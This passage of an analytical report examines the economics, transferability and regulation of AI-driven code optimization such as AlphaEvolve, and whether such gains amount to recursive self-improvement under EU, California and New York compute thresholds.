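$$0.007 \times M \times \$2 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \approx \$123 \times M \text{ per year}.$$

Suppose an organisation spends \$50,000 on the evaluator, the search, checking and installation.

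| Accelerators | Capacity recovered | Value per year | Time to recover \$50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 accelerators | \$12,000 | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 7 accelerators | \$123,000 | 5 months |
| 100,000 | 700 accelerators | \$12 million | 36 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 7,000 accelerators | \$123 million | under 4 hours |

With 100 accelerators, the saving is less than one chip, and the project probably isn't worthwhile. An organization with 1,000 gains the equivalent of seven more, which is useful but won't change what it can do. One with a million gains the equivalent of 7,000, enough to fill a small data center that it no longer needs to build. The last two rows may be too generous, because a large company would also spend more on testing and a careful rollout.

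Cheaper models would barely change the payback times in the table. If the search costs \$50 of the \$50,000, a free model would shorten the payback time by a tenth of a percent. A reusable simulator would shorten it much more, since the organisation could spread its cost over many searches. Reusable simulators also help large companies, which have more systems to improve with each evaluator.

The table assumes that everyone saves the same percentage, which probably isn't true. Halving the cost of a \$1 million pipeline saves as much as cutting 1% from a \$50 million training run, and Klarna may have halved the cost of its own pipeline. AlphaEvolve's cache policies similarly gained much more on recordings that few researchers had worked on than on the standard tests. Smaller organisations may therefore gain a good deal from these searches, mostly by removing waste that the largest AI companies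 have already removed from their own systems.

Recovered capacity is also useful only if there is work to fill it. A company with jobs waiting benefits immediately, but one whose cluster is idle at night doesn't.

### Which discoveries work elsewhere

Google published its scheduling function in full, so anyone can copy it, but it may not produce the same gain elsewhere. Novikov and colleagues describe the function as "tailored to Google's workloads and capacity". Their test on newer workloads shows that it still works on Google's fleet, but doesn't show whether it would work on other fleets, where the jobs and machines may be quite different.

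This scoring could spread small jobs across machines and leave no room for a large one. Suppose a cluster has two empty machines, each with 8 CPUs and 32 GB of memory, and two jobs arrive that need 2 CPUs and 8 GB each. The first job goes to machine A. The second goes to machine B, which is still empty and scores higher (−2.5, against −2.67 for A). A third job that needs 8 CPUs and 32 GB then fits on neither machine. Best fit would have put both small jobs on A and kept B free.

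AlphaEvolve's scheduling function spreads jobs out, which could make large jobs wait on a small cluster. Google's fleet has many thousands of machines, so another empty one is probably available, and Borg weighs other objectives besides this function. The function also considers only CPUs and memory. Accelerators are usually the scarcest resource in a cluster for training AI models, so the function would need to include them before it could help much there.

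The problem formulation should transfer better than the function. An outside team could use Google's function as a seed program, add accelerators as a third resource and run a new search on its own logs. The search might cost tens of dollars, as in the Berkeley case studies, but the team would still need a simulator.

Other discoveries depend on particular hardware. The tiling rule suits one kernel on Google's TPUs, and the attention code suits one configuration of one model, so neither would be much use on other chips even if Google published the code. The circuit changes are useful only to people who design chips. The 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices is a mathematical result, so it is valid everywhere, but it hasn't yet saved anyone computing time.

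Improvements to hardware and software that many organisations share are the discoveries most likely to spread. TTT-Discover's kernel was the fastest known entry on three chips other than the one used in its search, and a large part of the AI industry uses NVIDIA chips. Google's inlining rule runs in the open-source compiler LLVM, but Google has tried it only on its own programs. Other developers would have to test it on theirs, which takes little more than rebuilding the compiler and measuring the size of the compiled programs.

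## What the evidence says about limits on AI self-improvement

AlphaEvolve's results seem to support a simple argument that governments can control AI self-improvement by regulating a few companies:

1. Finding AI-made optimizations that matter requires frontier resources.
2. Only a few organisations have those resources.
3. Rules for those organisations therefore reach the self-improvement that matters.

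### Where the argument breaks

The first premise is too strong as a claim about finding optimizations. An open-weight model wrote the fastest known kernel for part of AlphaFold, and the Berkeley team improved on published systems methods for tens of dollars, though it used closed models. The premise holds better for searches that need a company's private records or a large training run for every test.

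It may also hold for software that people have already optimized heavily. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times as fast. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated very roughly that each 1% speedup takes people 16 hours of work, or about \$2,500. It then gave six AI models up to \$10,000 each to improve an already fast version. At \$2,500 per 1%, that would pay for a speedup of about 4%, but according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, AI agents have made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimizes code to a robot that helps to pick apples, and the worry is that it picks only the low-hanging ones. Experts have worked on Google's training code for years, so the next 1%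 there could be expensive for anyone, including Google.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the resource. Open-weight models matched Gemini 2.0 on several of AlphaEvolve's problems within about a year, and any Google Cloud customer can now rent AlphaEvolve itself. Fleets of a million accelerators are still rare. The number of AI agents a company can afford to run might also become a scarce resource. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each frontier laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. A laboratory that size could search for improvements to every kernel it uses, where an outsider would have to pick one. But the predicted growth is a commentator's forecast, and nobody has measured what so many parallel searches would find.

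If discovering optimizations takes few resources but deployment is concentrated in a few companies, the argument's first premise is false. Replacing "finding" with "profiting from" fixes both premises, but then the conclusion is only that rules for the largest companies apply to the large-scale use of an optimization, not the search for it. If a government stopped these companies from running automated research, a university group could still find a faster kernel and publish it, and the companies could install it like any other open-source code.

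| Possible rule | Effect on searches elsewhere | Effect on large-scale use |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the strongest models | small, where open-weight models are good enough | none |
| Stop large companies' own automated research | none | small, since they can adopt published programs |
| Limit the size of training runs | almost none | direct, but better algorithms weaken it |
| Require reports on the internal use of AI | none | regulators learn more but prevent nothing |

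### What current laws count

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. None of them limits how much training or automated research developers can do.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps (European Commission's *Article 51*). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, has the same threshold. California and New York set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations and impose their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above \$500 million (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm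 Davis Polk.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | above $10^{25}$ operations | above $10^{26}$ | above $10^{26}$ |
| Revenue | not part of the presumption | over \$500 million for the heaviest duties | over \$500 million for the heaviest duties |
| Other route to coverage | the Commission can classify a model by capability or impact | none in the definition | none in the definition |
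| Updating the threshold | the Commission can amend it | yearly recommendations from 2027 | yearly report from 2028 may recommend changes |

An evolutionary code search with a fixed model does no training, so it adds nothing to these totals, however many model calls and tests it makes. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models also fall outside New York's definition of a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This excludes a firm that runs OpenEvolve on an open-weight model and a customer of AlphaEvolve's cloud service.

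Training the model during the search makes little difference. California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the amounts are tiny. A TTT-Discover run cost about \$500, which would rent a \$2-an-hour chip for 250 hours. If the chip performs $10^{15}$ operations per second, the run uses at most

$$250 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} = 9 \times 10^{20}\ \text{operations},$$

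about 11,000 times less than the EU threshold and 110,000 times less than the American one. In the EU, someone who modifies an existing model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute (European Commission's *General FAQ*). The American definitions seem to require that the developer itself used the computing power, so fine-tuning someone else's very large model wouldn't be enough.

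The computing used in a search could still count towards a model's total in the EU if the results became training data, though a search for a faster kernel produces no such data. The EU's guidelines count the computing used to generate synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Novikov and colleagues suggested training future Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve helps current ones achieve, and some of the computing used to produce that data might then count towards the next model's total.

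California and New York require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models and normally to send the state a summary every three months. This covers a code search run by a model above the threshold. Both states define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over \$1 billion in damage, because a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The definition doesn't include making training cheaper, so a search that saves 1% of a training run doesn't trigger a report by itself, though a laboratory could report on self-improvement as a step towards losing control.

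The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). A laboratory could therefore use an unreleased model to speed up research on its successor without having to meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models.

The American texts cover academic and open-weight work only briefly. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. In California, publishing the weights of a frontier model counts as deploying it, so the publisher has duties at release, but people who download the model don't inherit them. California's legislators wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and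 that new legislation may then be necessary.

Laws that count training compute also miss most of the computing that AI research uses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% into experiments. It also quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal model calls that write code had grown 100-fold in six months. Code search uses this kind of model call, and there are no public figures for how much of any laboratory's research budget it takes.

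### Open tools or large training runs

This could mean that regulators can no longer control the method. The search loop is public, OpenEvolve is free, and open-weight models can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded them. A typical open-source run costs less than a dollar in model calls at current prices. A licence for code search would be almost impossible to enforce, because a search looks much like ordinary programming with an AI assistant. A compute threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a large part of the software industry.

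The other reading is that the method does little without a large training run to speed up, because a small percentage speedup saves little compute on a small run. Large runs also need many chips in a few data centers, which are much easier to detect than a student running OpenEvolve. So a limit on the size of training runs would still constrain the companies that gain the most from the method.

These readings are compatible, since one is about discovery and the other about use. They conflict only if discoveries from outside can make up for a limit on large runs, and that depends on the kind of discovery. Google's tiling rule makes a chip work faster without reducing the number of operations. Under a cap of $10^{26}$ operations, a company using it would finish sooner and pay less but couldn't train a larger model. Better training methods, by contrast, get more capability from each operation.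 If ShinkaEvolve's formula for spreading work among experts helps at large scale, for example, a company could use it to train a better model under the same cap.

Algorithmic progress already weakens compute thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that it cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability to a third each year, or to a tenth on a more recent estimate. A capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would then take $10^{25}$ in about two years at the first rate, or one year at the second. The AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's threshold in response to algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware.

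There is some evidence that better algorithms need large runs to pay off. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found in 2025 that algorithmic progress in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, had been faster at frontier scale (2.5 times a year) than at small scale (1.5 times). In an extreme version of this pattern, capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

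where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising $A$ to 1,000 leaves it at 100, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithms. A cap on compute would then also cap capability, whatever outsiders discovered.

Cunningham and colleagues qualify this conclusion because researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale in the expectation that compute would keep growing. If a law stopped that growth, researchers would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. A cap might therefore work well at first and less well later.

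### Whether a 1% gain is self-improvement

The third step of the argument assumes that results like AlphaEvolve's are a form of self-improvement. A METR research note (2026) lists several meanings of "recursive self-improvement". Some people use the term for any feedback in which a model's capabilities help produce better models. Others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or for improvement without human involvement. This last meaning is closer to the "full" version in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which AI systems build their own successors.

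AlphaEvolve meets only the loosest of these definitions, because people chose the kernel, built the evaluator and installed the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that changing one component doesn't necessarily improve a system's ability to do research. The tiling rule is an especially clear example because it doesn't change the result of any multiplication. It gave Google the same Gemini model 1% sooner. To get a better model, Google would have to use the saved time for more training or more experiments.

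*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test. A system makes a recursive gain if it helps build a successor that is better at improving AI, either by needing less effort for a similar advance or by getting further on the same budget. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue across a sequence of systems. Google could test for a recursive gain by giving an older and a newer Gemini the same kernel, budget and evaluator. If the newer model did better, Google would also have to show that the faster training contributed to its lead. The AlphaEvolve white paper contains no such test.

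#### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues worked out when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or compute. Slightly simplified, their condition is

$$r \times u \times k > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%, and $u$ is the proportional rise in research effort when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The third factor, $k$, is the number of points models gain when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. The estimates from existing data are $r = 1$ and $k = 6.5$, so progress would sustain its own acceleration if $u$ were above $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ by one point, so the newer model would have to make research about 15% more productive than the older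 one.

They estimate that $u$ has been about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI, and the index rose by 16 points over the period, which gives $(\ln 4)/16 \approx 0.087$. The estimate is probably too high, because the reported speedup is very likely exaggerated and engineering is only part of research.

AlphaEvolve's gain is small in this model. A 1% saving in training time is roughly equivalent to 1% more compute, which would add about 0.065 points, a fifteenth of the difference between the two Claude models. With $u$ at 8.7%, research effort would rise by about 0.56%. The next round would add about 0.32%, and later rounds would add progressively less, for a total of about 2.3% including the original 1%. To triple efficiency in a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues assume for ordinary algorithmic progress, a company would need about 110 separate gains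 of 1%, or one every three or four days.

The feedback is much weaker if a search can improve only one kernel. Google's kernel took about 4–5% of training time, so by Amdahl's law the product $r \times u \times k$ would fall from 0.56 to 0.02–0.03, and fall further with each speedup.

Kernels also have low ceilings, as Cunningham and colleagues call them. A kernel that uses 50% of a chip's potential can at most double in speed, while some other algorithms have become orders of magnitude more efficient. AI could therefore cause a temporary "growth spurt" that ends once the easy parts are close to their limits. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing new model architectures. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey by Mingguang Chen and two co-authors,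 similarly reports that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement are in areas with formal checks, and that the weakest rely on a model's assessment of its own work. People still set the direction of research. For AlphaEvolve, the easiest targets to score, such as kernels, may also have the least room to improve.

#### Why the estimate could be wrong

The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives $r = 1$. If efficiency instead grew tenfold each year, the highest estimate they cite, and effort still tripled, $r$ would be $\ln 10/\ln 3 \approx 2.1$. The threshold for $u$ would then drop to about 7%, below their 9% estimate of $u$, and the model would predict self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort has probably also grown faster recently because laboratories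 use far more AI for coding, which would raise the threshold again.

The past may also be a poor guide. Cunningham and colleagues think $u$ is rising as models become more useful to researchers. They cite a forecasting study from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that effective compute, which combines hardware growth with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In its research note, METR calls the calibration very loose and says a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

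Better data would help to settle the question, but the laboratories hold most of it. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and model calls, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Chen's survey finds that the least developed part of the field is measuring self-improvement well enough for governance. If a laboratory greatly increased its use of code search without training a new model, the share of its research spending that goes to model calls would rise, but a training-compute threshold would not detect the change.
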